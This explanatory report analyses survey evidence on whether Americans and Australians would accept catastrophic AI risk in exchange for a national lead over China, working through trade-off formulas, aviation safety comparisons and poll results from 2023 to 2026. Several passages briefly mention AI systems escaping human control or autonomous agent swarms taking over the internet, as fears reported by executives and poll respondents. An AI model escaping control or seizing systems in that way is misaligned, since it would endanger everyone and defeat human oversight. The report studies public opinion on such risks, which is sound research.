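# Public willingness to accept catastrophic AI risk in exchange for national advantage

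## What does it mean to accept catastrophic risk for national advantage?

Some people who build artificial intelligence (AI) believe it could cause a catastrophe, and at worst end human life. The governments of the United States and China see it as a source of economic and military power. Safety rules, such as compulsory tests before a company releases a new system, might make a catastrophe less likely, but they might also slow down the country that adopts them. Political leaders and companies, especially in the United States, therefore often argue that such rules would let a foreign rival, usually China, take the lead.

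It takes surveys to find out whether the public accepts this argument, and the question is harder to ask than it seems. A person who tells a pollster that America should race ahead may be willing to accept a greater risk of catastrophe in order to win, or may instead think that the risk is imaginary or that racing is safer.

### The argument as leaders make it

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) argues that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI and must win it, as it won the space race, because whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem" will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. The private sector must therefore be "unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape". The plan calls on federal agencies to find rules that needlessly hinder AI and revise or repeal them, and to consider a state's own AI rules before giving it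 AI-related funding. President Trump had already revoked Joe Biden's executive order on the safe development of AI.

The White House concedes that the inner workings of the most advanced AI systems are "poorly understood" and that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. It asks for research on the problem, on the grounds that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defense and other work where lives are at stake. The plan's introduction has several paragraphs on the benefits of victory (new drugs, new materials, the reading of ancient scrolls) and two sentences on misuse, theft and "unforeseen risks." It does not specify how large a risk would be too large.

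In September 2026 the heads of several leading American AI companies backed a slowdown in AI development. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that on September 12 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of autonomous agents powerful enough to take over the internet. He asked the companies to slow down together, under safety standards that democratic governments would coordinate, and he also wanted negotiations with China. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him.

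Trump refused the next day. He told reporters in Ireland that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins." Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, report that he allowed for some guardrails but said critics were "bringing up things that won't happen", and that he thought winning would itself help to deal with the risks. House Speaker Mike Johnson took a milder position and wanted "some safety measures", provided that America did not lose its edge. Within days Trump was calling the push for a slowdown a hoax and, according to Hsiao (2026), in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*, a conspiracy that benefits China. He had dinner with Amodei on September 27, and Kitson (2026), in *Trump meets Anthropic CEO amid calls to slow down AI development*, reported the next day that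 he still argued strict regulation could let China overtake the United States.

His administration objects to a general slowdown, but not to every restraint. In June 2026, as Garekar notes, it banned two of Anthropic's advanced models for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards.

Trump's remarks combine claims with quite different implications. If the disaster "won't happen", racing doesn't reduce safety and there is no risk to accept. If winning helps to deal with the risks, racing is a safety policy. Only people who believe that racing adds to the danger, but want to race anyway because they think the lead is worth it, are accepting catastrophic risk for national advantage. Pollsters can easily count people with these different views together, since the same sentence from a politician can appeal to all of them.

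### Catastrophe, accident and advantage

Catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that kills or permanently harms a very large number of people, up to human extinction. Accident risk is the chance of harm that nobody intended, such as an AI system failing or escaping human control. The two overlap, but some accidents are too small to be catastrophes, such as a medical program recommending the wrong dose to one patient. Terrorists could also cause a catastrophe deliberately by using AI to make a biological weapon.

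National advantage is a country's economic, military or technological lead over its rivals. American officials mean all three. The web page for *America's AI Action Plan* lists data centers, computing hardware and AI models among the fields in which the country already leads, and a shorter government page, *AI Action Plan*, promises "economic and security benefits" to whoever has the largest AI ecosystem. A member of the public who hears "lead in AI" may think of jobs, drones or only a general sense of national pride.

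The worst AI catastrophes would harm people everywhere, including in the country that gained the advantage. Analysts in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) say that an extinction event would devastate both China and the United States. Americans who say they would accept the risk are therefore also accepting it on behalf of people in other countries, who would share the danger but not the advantage. How much this matters depends on whether a respondent counts deaths in those countries.

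People also disagree widely about the size of the danger. The same article cites a senior safety researcher at Anthropic who puts the chance that AI could "kill all humans" in the next decade at 10%. Trump told a conference in Los Angeles that robots were not going to take over the world. If a survey doesn't specify the probability of catastrophe, each respondent has to assume one, and their assumptions could differ as much as these two views.

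### How surveys put the question

The simplest survey question asks people to rate, for example, how important it is from 0 to 10 that the United States leads in AI. Respondents give up nothing by answering 10, so researchers who want to know what people would give up have to use other designs.

In a trade-off question, people must choose between two things they want. A pollster might ask, "Should the United States develop AI quickly to stay ahead of China, or slowly to make sure that it is safe?" This wording implies that speed and safety conflict. Neither answer fits a respondent who thinks that good rules would help American companies, or that an American lead would make the world safer.

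A survey experiment gives randomly chosen groups different wording or information and compares their answers. Half of the sample might read a plain question about compulsory safety tests, while the other half answers the same question after reading that China is catching up. The added statement is a rivalry frame, which is wording that presents AI as a contest with a foreign country. Because people are assigned to the groups at random, a difference in their answers that is too large to be explained by chance can be attributed to the added statement. The experiment measures the effect of reading about the rival at that moment, on top of whatever people had already heard.

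A before-and-after survey asks people the same question twice, with an argument in between. An interviewer might ask whether they support compulsory tests, tell them that the tests would help China, and ask again. This lets researchers see individual people change their minds. But respondents can also guess what the researcher is looking for, and some may change their answer to please the interviewer, while others keep theirs to look consistent. If they hear an argument from only one side, their second answer is a poor guide to what would happen in a real debate, where the other side would reply.

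The most elaborate design is the conjoint experiment, in which people choose between proposals whose features vary at random. One proposal might combine independent testing, a year's delay and a Chinese lead, and the other no testing, no delay and an American lead. After many such choices, researchers can estimate how much each feature matters. If one feature is a stated probability of catastrophe, they can also estimate roughly how much added risk people would accept for a given advantage. But the choices are hypothetical, and people comparing half a dozen features in a minute may attend to only one or two.

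### The trade as a formula

An exchange rate of this kind has a simple mathematical form. Racing is worth it to a person if

added probability of catastrophe × loss from the catastrophe < added probability of leading × value of the lead.

The value of the lead here is the difference between a world in which one's own country leads and one in which the rival does. Someone with little national pride may still value the lead very highly as protection if they fear what the rival would do with it.

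Suppose that racing raises the chance of catastrophe from 1% to 3%, and the chance of leading from 50% to 70%. (These numbers, and all those in the examples that follow, are invented for illustration.) The added risk is 2 percentage points, a percentage point being the unit of difference between two percentages, and the added chance of leading is 20 percentage points. Write *L* for the loss and *V* for the value of the lead:

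0.02 × *L* < 0.20 × *V*, and therefore *V* > *L* / 10.

For someone to accept a one in ten chance of catastrophe in exchange for the lead, the lead must be worth at least a tenth as much to him as avoiding the catastrophe. At exactly a tenth, he is indifferent between giving up the lead and taking the risk. If the catastrophe is an attack that kills a million people, and every life counts equally, the lead has to be worth at least a hundred thousand lives, and some people might say that it is. If the catastrophe is human extinction, the lead has to be worth at least a tenth of everything humanity would lose, and the economic benefits of setting technical standards look small in comparison.

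Beliefs about the probabilities matter as much as values do. A second person might think that racing adds only a tenth of a percentage point to the risk, with everything else the same. To favor racing, this person needs to value the lead only one two-hundredth as much as avoiding the catastrophe. Both people may tell a pollster that America should race, but the pollster would learn very little from that answer about how either would weigh a danger they agreed was real.

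The formula is crude. It treats a small chance of a huge loss as equivalent to a larger chance of a smaller one, and many people do not think like that. It also assumes that a large enough benefit could make up for the catastrophe. Altman seemed to reject this kind of trade-off when he wrote, in a post quoted by ABC News, "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness." A person who means this literally about extinction will refuse even a tiny added risk of it, no matter how valuable the lead.

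Still, the formula helps show where people disagree. The law article *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the argument that a country should drop safety oversight to win the AI race, and identifies three assumptions behind it. The first is that a lead will last, which concerns the value of the lead. The second is that regulation slows innovation considerably, which concerns how much racing raises the chance of leading. The third is that racing without safeguards makes a country more secure on balance, even after counting the dangers of the technology itself.

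Abiri rejects all of them. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months, which suggests that nobody keeps a lead for long. Abiri also argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and can attract investment, while deregulation would put the means of cyberattack and biological attack within reach of many more people. The evidence on the gap is the most concrete, but it supports both sides. A lead that disappears in months is worth less, but when two countries are nearly level, a short delay is more likely to change which one is ahead. The claim about investment has weaker support because, as Abiri acknowledges, much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules.

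### When racing looks like the safer choice

In the trade-off described so far, racing gives a country a lead but increases the risk of catastrophe. Trump's suggestion that winning would help to deal with the dangers is different, because on this view the lead itself would reduce the risk. The reasoning is that somebody will build powerful AI in any case, that an accident anywhere could harm everyone, and that the rival would build it less carefully.

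Under these assumptions the total accident risk has two parts:

(chance of leading × accident risk when leading) + (chance that the rival leads × accident risk when the rival leads).

Every accident in this example is large enough to count as a catastrophe. Suppose that one is 10% likely if the rival leads. A careful policy gives one's own country a 50% chance of leading and a 1% accident risk when it does. A racing policy gives a 70% chance of leading and a 3% accident risk. (In the earlier example 1% and 3% were the total risk. Here they apply only if one's own country leads.)

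| Policy | Chance of leading | Accident risk when leading | Accident risk when the rival leads | Total accident risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 50% | 1% | 10% | 5.5% |
| Racing, rival unchanged | 70% | 3% | 10% | 5.1% |
| Racing, rival more careless | 70% | 3% | 12% | 5.7% |

The careful policy carries a 0.5% risk of catastrophe from one's own side and 5% from the rival, for a total of 5.5%. Racing carries 2.1% and 3%, for a total of 5.1%. Racing makes one's own AI three times as dangerous, but it lowers the total risk because the rival, whose AI is even more dangerous, becomes less likely to build it first. On these figures, someone who didn't care which country led should prefer racing, and it would be a mistake to record that person as willing to accept catastrophic risk to win.

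This result holds only while the rival's accident risk stays below about 11.3%. If the rival responds to the race by cutting corners, so that its risk rises from 10% to 12%, racing gives 2.1% plus 3.6%, or 5.7%, and the careful policy becomes the safer one. Someone might still want to race, but for a different reason. Racing now adds 0.2 percentage points of risk and raises the chance of leading by 20 percentage points, so by the earlier formula the lead must be worth at least a hundredth as much as avoiding the catastrophe. This person would be accepting a small added risk in exchange for a better chance of leading, whereas at 10% racing was the less risky policy.

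Much therefore depends on what the rival would do, and the evidence from September 2026 is mixed. Hsiao reports that Chinese state media dismissed the proposed slowdown as an American strategy of containment, which gives little reason to think Beijing would have slowed down in return. Two weeks later, after a summit in Washington, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold talks on AI in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The agreement is modest and does not commit either side to slow down.

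Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee who resigned over the dangers of AI, said on American television that he hoped for "mutual slowing". The table does not include this option. If both countries were careful enough to bring their accident risk down to 1%, the total risk would be 1% whichever country led, a much larger reduction than the difference between 5.5% and 5.1%. Such an agreement may or may not be achievable, but a survey that offers only "race" and "slow down alone" gives respondents no way to choose it.

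### What an ideal question would state

An ideal survey question would state the size of the risk, the size of the advantage and the rival's likely response. It might read: "If the United States develops AI as fast as it can, the chance of a disaster that kills most people on Earth rises from 1% to 3%. The chance that the United States, rather than China, has the strongest economy and armed forces rises from 50% to 70%. China will continue at its present speed either way. What should the United States do?" A researcher could then change one figure at a time for randomly chosen groups and see at what level support for racing drops. Everyone would be answering the same question, though the answers would be imperfect because few people have practice weighing 1% against 3%.

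Most real survey questions specify none of these things. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) asked people to rate the importance of American leadership from 0 to 10, without mentioning anything they would have to give up for it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes a September 2026 poll in which people rated keeping AI under human control and competing with China as separate goals. Respondents could call both extremely important without deciding which should take priority.

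## How much catastrophic risk from AI do people say they would accept?

Long before pollsters asked about AI, researchers estimated how much danger people will accept from a technology either by looking at the risks people already live with or by asking them.

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr compared the deaths per hour caused by activities such as driving, flying, hunting and skiing with the benefits people got from them. He assumed that society had reached a sensible balance between the two by trial and error. He concluded that, for a similar benefit, people accept roughly a thousand times more risk from an activity they choose than from one that others impose on them. He also concluded that the risk people accept rises with roughly the cube of the benefit, so twice the benefit goes with about eight times the risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier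 AI* (2024) reports that some regulators have similarly reviewed the risks people take in common activities like driving.

But people may live with a risk because they don't know how large it is, or because they can't avoid it. So the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and his colleagues asked people directly, in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978). Their 76 participants, members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their spouses, said how much safer each of 30 activities and technologies would have to be to be acceptable, or how much riskier it could be and still be acceptable. They thought most of them were too dangerous as they stood, which counts against Starr's assumption of a balance between risk and benefit. Consistent with Starr's findings, they allowed more risk where they saw more benefit, and were stricter about involuntary risks.

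They were also stricter about hazards that were new, poorly understood or beyond the control of the people exposed. They rated nuclear power badly on nearly every count and also dreaded it. This strictness is understandable, since a skier enjoys the risky activity and can stop at any time, while a family living downwind of a reactor can do little except trust the operator. A disaster that kills thousands at once also destroys the families and institutions that would have helped the survivors recover.

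AI is hard to place on this scale because its risks vary so much. A student who asks a chatbot for help with an essay chooses to take a small risk, while human extinction caused by AI would be irreversible and involuntary for almost everyone. People's answers to a pollster about how safe "AI" should be depend a lot on which of these risks they have in mind.

### An aviation standard for AI

The best-known attempt to ask about acceptable AI risk is the Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA) 2025, in which University of Queensland researchers questioned 933 Australians. The university's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) dates the survey's technical report to November 26, 2025. One of the researchers, Noetel (2026), reports in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* that 94% of respondents "expect" AI systems to be at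 least as safe as commercial aviation. He adds that expert forecasters put the risk from AI at least 4,000 times higher than that level, and AI experts 30,000 times higher.

Noetel reports the result but not the wording of the question. He takes "expect" to mean that respondents demand this level of safety, but it could also mean that they predict it. It is also unclear whether they were thinking about catastrophes. In October 2025 the polling company Roy Morgan (2025) asked 1,413 Australians whether AI "presents a risk of human extinction in the next two decades", and 75% said no. Most people who want AI to be as safe as flying therefore probably don't believe in the danger to which Noetel applies their answer. Many may have meant only that AI products should not accidentally hurt their users.

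The 4,000 comes from a comparison of average deaths. Noetel puts the risk of death in commercial aviation at 1 in 30 million per flight, or about 150 deaths a year. Four thousand times 150 is 600,000 deaths a year, or about 1,640 a day, and this is where he gets his image of five Dreamliners crashing daily. AI is obviously not killing 600,000 people a year. The number is an expected value, which multiplies the deaths in a possible disaster by the chance that it happens. With about eight billion people alive,

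600,000 / 8,000,000,000 = 0.000075, or about 1 in 13,000.

A yearly chance of human extinction of 1 in 13,000 would therefore cause, on average, 4,000 times as many deaths as commercial aviation. By 2100, that chance adds up to a little under 0.6%. The forecasts Noetel cites are higher, at 2% to 12% by 2100, because they are for catastrophes, which need not kill everyone. A 2% chance by 2100 gives 600,000 expected deaths a year if the average catastrophe would kill a little over two billion people.

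If the public tolerates 150 expected deaths a year from AI, and extinction is the only danger, the highest acceptable chance of extinction is about 1 in 53 million a year.

### Is the comparison fair?

A different count of aviation deaths would change the ratio but not the conclusion. Learmount (2026), in *The art, science and AI of reviewing global airline safety performance*, counts 420 deaths in 11 fatal airline accidents in 2025, nearly three times Noetel's figure. By that count, AI is about 1,400 times as dangerous as flying. The ratio also depends on how often a person flies. Someone who takes ten flights a year runs a yearly risk of 1 in 3 million, so a 1 in 13,000 chance of extinction is only about 225 times worse. But passengers choose to fly, and by Starr's ratio they should tolerate far less risk from a hazard they cannot avoid.

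Averaging is a more serious difficulty. Aviation kills some people nearly every year and the rest of the world carries on. An extinction risk of 1 in 13,000 kills nobody in almost every year and then kills everybody, including any chance of later generations. Some regulators refuse to treat such patterns as equivalent. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* cites a Dutch limit for nuclear accidents that falls with the square of the number of deaths:

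highest acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 10 × *N* people = 1 / (100,000 × *N*²).

Dutch regulators allow a yearly chance of at most 1 in 100,000 for an accident that kills ten people, 1 in 10 million for one that kills a hundred, and 1 in a billion for one that kills a thousand. Each time the toll rises tenfold, the permitted probability falls a hundredfold, whereas keeping expected deaths constant would lower it only tenfold. If the regulators are right to treat large accidents this way, Noetel's figure of 4,000 understates the gap. But limits vary across industries and jurisdictions, and the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion.

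The 94% probably didn't have a number in mind, either. Most passengers know that flying is very safe, but few could say whether the risk per flight is 1 in 30,000 or 1 in 30 million. Experts, not the public, agreed on aviation's standard failure rate of one in a billion, according to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026). That paper, which proposes a way to certify AI systems, calls for public deliberation on acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI. No major jurisdiction has yet held one. Companies have done little better. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades AI developers' safety policies, gives one developer a zero for consulting the public or regulators about how much risk is tolerable.

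So the aviation result is good evidence that Australians want AI to be very safe, but weak evidence for any particular limit. The question also didn't mention what people would have to give up for that safety. Starr and Fischhoff both found that people accept more risk when they see more benefit, but Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026) found that 64% of Australians think AI's potential risks to society outweigh its potential benefits, up from 52% in 2024.

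### How large people think the risk is

A person who thinks AI is already less dangerous than flying gives up nothing by demanding that it meet an aviation safety standard. The demand matters much more if people think the present danger is large, as many in the United States do.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, found that 73% of Americans were "very" (38%) or "somewhat" (35%) concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Another 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. The question measures worry rather than perceived probability, and someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% has good reason to be very concerned. Respondents were also more worried about people using AI to harm humanity (52%) than about autonomous AI agents doing so (33%), so losing control of AI is only part of what they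 fear.

Other polls come closer to asking how likely the disaster is, and their results vary widely. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes a Politico poll of 2,064 adults from mid-September, in which 17% called the destruction of humanity "almost certain", 20% saw a "significant" risk and 26% a moderate one, or 63% in all. Trump voters were less worried than Harris voters, but 60% of them still saw at least a moderate risk. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53% of adults in an October 2025 YouGov survey for Yahoo News thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. But Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that only 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought human extinction from AI likely in a poll that ended in early June 2026.

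Opinion may have changed between those dates, and registered voters differ from adults in general. Still, a fall from 53% to 27% and then a rise to 63% is hard to explain as a change of mind. People probably have no settled estimate and respond to the question's wording and answer scale.

The research group Rethink Priorities ran into this problem in 2023. In April, it asked Americans to rate the likelihood of extinction from AI on a verbal scale, and estimated that 66% of the population thought it "not at all likely". In June, it asked 2,407 adults for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 15%, so about half of the population gave that figure or higher. If nobody had changed their mind between the surveys, at least 16% of Americans would have described a chance of 15% or more as "not at all likely".

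Some people probably did change their minds. Shortly before the June survey, prominent AI researchers and executives had signed a public statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, and respondents rated that statement in the survey. But asking for a percentage also changes the answers. People who have never thought about a number may pick one that feels low, such as 10%. Rethink Priorities warned that respondents may not understand what different probabilities imply.

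In June, Americans' average estimate of the chance of extinction was 26%, well above the median, because a minority gave very high figures. Few people gave an answer near 26%. The most common answer was about 1%, and an estimated 13% of people would have said exactly zero.

Some questionnaires don't let people give very small probabilities. The survey in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) had people use a slider from 0% to 100%, in steps of 1%, to show how likely AI is to cause extinction "in the next decade or two". The lowest answer above zero, 1%, is equivalent to about 1 in 2,000 a year over twenty years. A respondent who believed the annual risk was 1 in 13,000, the figure in Noetel's comparison, could choose only zero or a risk more than six times too high.

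Public estimates are not wildly different from researchers'. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The comparison is loose because that question covered more than extinction and set no deadline. Attendees at a Harvard event on AI existential risk gave an average estimate of 50.5% before it began, but most of them presumably came because they were already worried about the risk.

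The table puts these figures on one scale to show how far apart they are. It assumes a population of eight billion and treats extinction as the only danger.

| Level of risk | Average deaths a year | Equivalent yearly chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial aviation, according to Noetel | 150 | 1 in 53 million |
| Commercial aviation in 2025, according to Learmount | 420 | 1 in 19 million |
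| AI at 4,000 times Noetel's aviation figure | 600,000 | 1 in 13,000 |
| AI at 30,000 times Noetel's aviation figure | 4.5 million | 1 in 1,800 |
| AI, median American estimate in 2023 (15% by 2100) | 17 million | 1 in 470 |

The median American in 2023 thus estimated a risk more than 100,000 times larger than the level nearly all Australians in 2025 said they wanted. These are different people in different years, and neither number should be taken literally, but there would still be a gap even if both numbers were off by a good deal.

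### Why people who fear AI still use it

Someone applying Starr's method today might conclude that Americans have accepted the risk, because they use the technology. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 67% had used AI at least a few times in the past month, although 42% expected it to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years. In the Yahoo News survey, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. Six months before its September poll, Quinnipiac University Poll found that Americans were using AI more but viewing it less favorably.

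Using AI does not show that a person accepts its catastrophic risk, because one person's use makes almost no difference to the danger. A skier can escape the risks of skiing by giving it up, but a chatbot user who cancels his subscription loses a useful tool and remains almost as exposed to a catastrophe as before. If a billion users together caused a 15% chance of extinction, in equal shares, one of them could lower it by about 1 in 7 billion by stopping. A person can consistently use AI and support strict rules for everyone, just as a motorist can drive to work and vote for cleaner air. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development, and 74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders.

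The risk of catastrophe does not seem to affect people's everyday decisions much. When SARA's researchers asked Australians what stops people using AI, the most common answers were privacy (57%) and distrust of the companies (32%). Rethink Priorities estimated in June 2023 that 68% of Americans worried at most "only a little bit" about AI's negative effects in their daily lives. In Jain's poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, and almost none of the 27% who thought extinction likely named it.

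Some of these voters surely don't believe what they told the pollster, since calling extinction "likely" has no consequences for them. Others may believe it but see nothing useful to do. People can also be certain of something without ranking it as a leading political issue, as is usually the case with their own eventual death.

### What people would take in exchange

Unlike the aviation question, SARA offered respondents benefits in return for the risk. Half would not accept even a 1% chance of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years.

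That is a very good offer from a selfish point of view. Someone with 40 years left to live who faces a 1% chance of losing all of them loses 0.4 years on average and gains nearly 20. The people who refused may have been thinking of their own or other people's children. They may have doubted that AI could deliver the benefit, or that the risk would stay at 1%. Some may believe that no benefit justifies risking a catastrophe.

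If everyone in the other half would take the offer, at least 44% of the sample both wanted AI to be as safe as flying and accepted a 1% chance of catastrophe for a large enough reward. Whether those answers conflict depends on what counts as a catastrophe. A 1% chance of an event that kills a million people comes to 10,000 expected deaths, roughly what aviation causes in 67 years at Noetel's rate. If the event kills two billion, the expected toll is 20 million, which is more than the aviation standard allows on any reading.

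Experts' estimates depend on the definition of catastrophe too. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk and gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual. The study counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused at least $100 billion of damage.

Four in five SARA respondents would also support waiting ten years for advanced AI if that cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support waiting 50 years. Many older respondents could not expect to live to the end of a 50-year delay, so those who supported it were presumably not thinking only of themselves. When the researchers asked, without giving any figures, whether the government should prioritize managing risks or driving innovation, 72% chose managing risks.

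Noetel concludes that even the lowest expert estimates far exceed "what the public will tolerate". This is a fair reading for the half who refused a 1% risk, but it goes too far for the others, because a large benefit changed what they would tolerate. The delay question was also based on the assumption that waiting ten years would cut the risk from 5% to 0.5%. A respondent who thinks another country would use those years to build the same systems less carefully has no reason to believe this.

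No published survey appears to have asked people whether they would accept a stated probability of catastrophe in exchange for a national lead. A reasonable guess from the Australian answers is that a lead would be unlikely to persuade most of the people who refused SARA's bargain. They would have to value it more than a stable climate and 20 more years of life, which would benefit everyone rather than one country. A lead is more likely to persuade someone who expects to live under the rival's power if the rival wins, because SARA's bargain offered no protection against that.

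## Do Americans choose AI safety or a lead over China?

SARA asked Australians to weigh the risk of catastrophe against a stable climate and longer lives. American pollsters have asked people to weigh AI's dangers against a national lead, though without saying how large those dangers are. Large majorities of Americans want their country to lead in AI, and equally large majorities would keep safety rules that slowed AI development. In one poll, more voters saw a Chinese lead as the greater danger than saw rapid development at home that way. These apparently contradictory results are easier to reconcile in light of what each question asked people to give up.

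### How much Americans value the lead

Americans rate a lead over China highly when they aren't asked to give anything up for it. In RAND's survey of 2,000 adults in spring 2025, 72% rated the importance of American leadership at 6 or more out of 10, including 37% who gave it a 10, meaning "critical to U.S. national interest". People answered almost identically when RAND asked how concerned they would be if China became the world leader, with 72% choosing 6 or more and 38% choosing 10.

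Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, found that a much lower share, 43%, called it extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. Another 34% called it somewhat important, and 22% called it not too or not at all important.

The drop from RAND's 72% to Pew's 43% a little over a year later is not good evidence that opinion changed, because the two figures count different answers. RAND's figure includes everyone who chose 6 or above. Someone who chose 6, one point past the middle of the scale, might well have told Pew that the lead was "somewhat" important, an answer Pew's figure leaves out. Counting only the 9s and 10s would lower RAND's figure to 44%, and including "somewhat" would raise Pew's to 77%. Other cutoffs would put RAND's figure at 85% (5 or above), 56% (8 or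 above) or 37% (10 only).

Both surveys found that men, older people and the better educated care more about leading. In Pew's, 56% of people aged 65 and over called it extremely or very important, compared with 26% of those under 30. So did 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats, including people who lean toward each party.

RAND also found that people who knew more about AI applications considered American leadership more important but were no more worried about a Chinese lead. RAND infers that many Americans want the lead because they see opportunity in AI, and that worry about China comes from broader views of the country. This matters for the trade-off with safety because someone who mainly wants the benefits of AI may lose little if America comes a close second.

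A lead over China looks less urgent when a poll asks about it alongside other goals. The Associated Press and the research organization NORC polled 2,140 adults on September 24–28, 2026 (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control and to protect workers. Most people also gave high importance to limiting environmental harm and to economic growth. About half did so for innovation, and slightly fewer for competing with China, which ranked last of the six goals.

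RAND concludes that the public seems to agree that winning the race "should be a top national priority." But RAND didn't ask people to compare the race with anything else, so its survey can't establish that. The AP-NORC result is evidence against RAND's conclusion, although "competing" is a weaker word than "leading" and may have attracted less enthusiasm. Labow notes that Democrats and Republicans gave similar weight to human control but differed over competition with other countries.

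Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, describes a similar ranking in a poll for the Human Artistry Campaign. AI guardrails and copyright protection were more popular than the view that it is important for America to lead China in technology. The campaign has an interest in this result because it is a coalition of creative organizations whose members' work is threatened by AI. The ranking also doesn't show what people would do if two of these goals conflicted.

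### When safety costs speed

The best-known trade-off question comes from Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit that former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen America's competitive position in technology. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports that in 2025, 80% of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Another 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant reducing the rules, and 11% were unsure. Support for maintaining the rules was 88% among Democrats and 79% among both Republicans and independents.

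In the same survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Since 80% would not weaken safety rules to speed up development, at least 59% of adults must have given both answers. This overlap is the best evidence that how highly a person rates American leadership is a poor guide to what they would sacrifice for it.

Other polls that mention slower development as a consequence of safety measures have found very similar results. In a Quinnipiac University poll from September 2026, 86% of respondents favored independent safety standards for AI companies even if the standards slowed development, and 9% opposed them. When offered four views of how fast American companies should go, 47% wanted them to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. In a Fox News poll from May, 80%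 of registered voters thought AI regulation should put protecting the public interest first, and 19% thought it should put promoting innovation first (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

Voters who accept slower AI development may not expect America to fall behind. They may think it is far enough ahead to keep its lead despite a delay, or that China will slow down too. Gallup's respondents had competition in mind to some extent, as 85% agreed that a global contest for the most advanced AI was already under way. But the question about the rules didn't link slower development to that contest, so respondents could support the rules without accepting that the country would lose its lead.

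The results also don't show what people thought the rules would protect them from. Gallup's phrase combines AI safety with data security, so a respondent who worries only about stolen medical records might choose the rules just as readily as one who fears extinction. Fortune quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, who worries most that self-driving trucks will take his job. He also mentioned the *Terminator* films, but said of the machines, "I don't know where it's going to land." Someone like him could favor caution for reasons that have little to do with catastrophic risk.

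If people won't give up ordinary protections for faster AI, they should be even less willing to accept a real chance of mass death for it, provided they believe the danger exists. If someone convinced them that the rules dealt only with an improbable catastrophe and did nothing for their data or jobs, some might want fewer rules.

### When safety costs the lead

The polling firm Change Research asked registered voters more directly about losing ground to competitors in two surveys, reported in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety* (Swartz, 2026). In March 2025, most preferred stricter rules at home even if these made American companies less competitive globally. In April 2026, most preferred stricter rules even if the United States might cede its lead in AI to China. The firm published both results without percentages and keeps the full figures in a data portal, so the published results don't show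 whether the majorities were closer to 51% or 75%.

The party results weakly suggest that giving up the lead over China was harder to accept than the first trade-off. In 2025, majorities of Republicans and of other voters supported stricter rules. For 2026, Swartz says only that more Republicans favored regulation than opposed it, including when it meant giving up the lead, which could be a majority or a split such as 45% to 40%. The March 2025 survey also found majority support for maintaining America's lead and for slowing China's AI development, so these voters, like Gallup's, cared about the contest.

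The phrase "falling behind China" in the article's title is stronger than the question's wording. In the question, the rules would only "potentially" cede the lead, so a respondent could choose them while believing this probably wouldn't happen.

In a December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten registered voters favored a careful approach to AI development to manage potential risks to the United States, while two in ten preferred to advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). Majorities in every group Balara compares chose caution.

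This preference predates the present administration. In late June 2024, the AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that advocates "a more cautious path" in AI development, polled 1,040 Americans and gave the results to TIME. Among both Democrats and Republicans, 75% preferred a careful, controlled approach over moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI.

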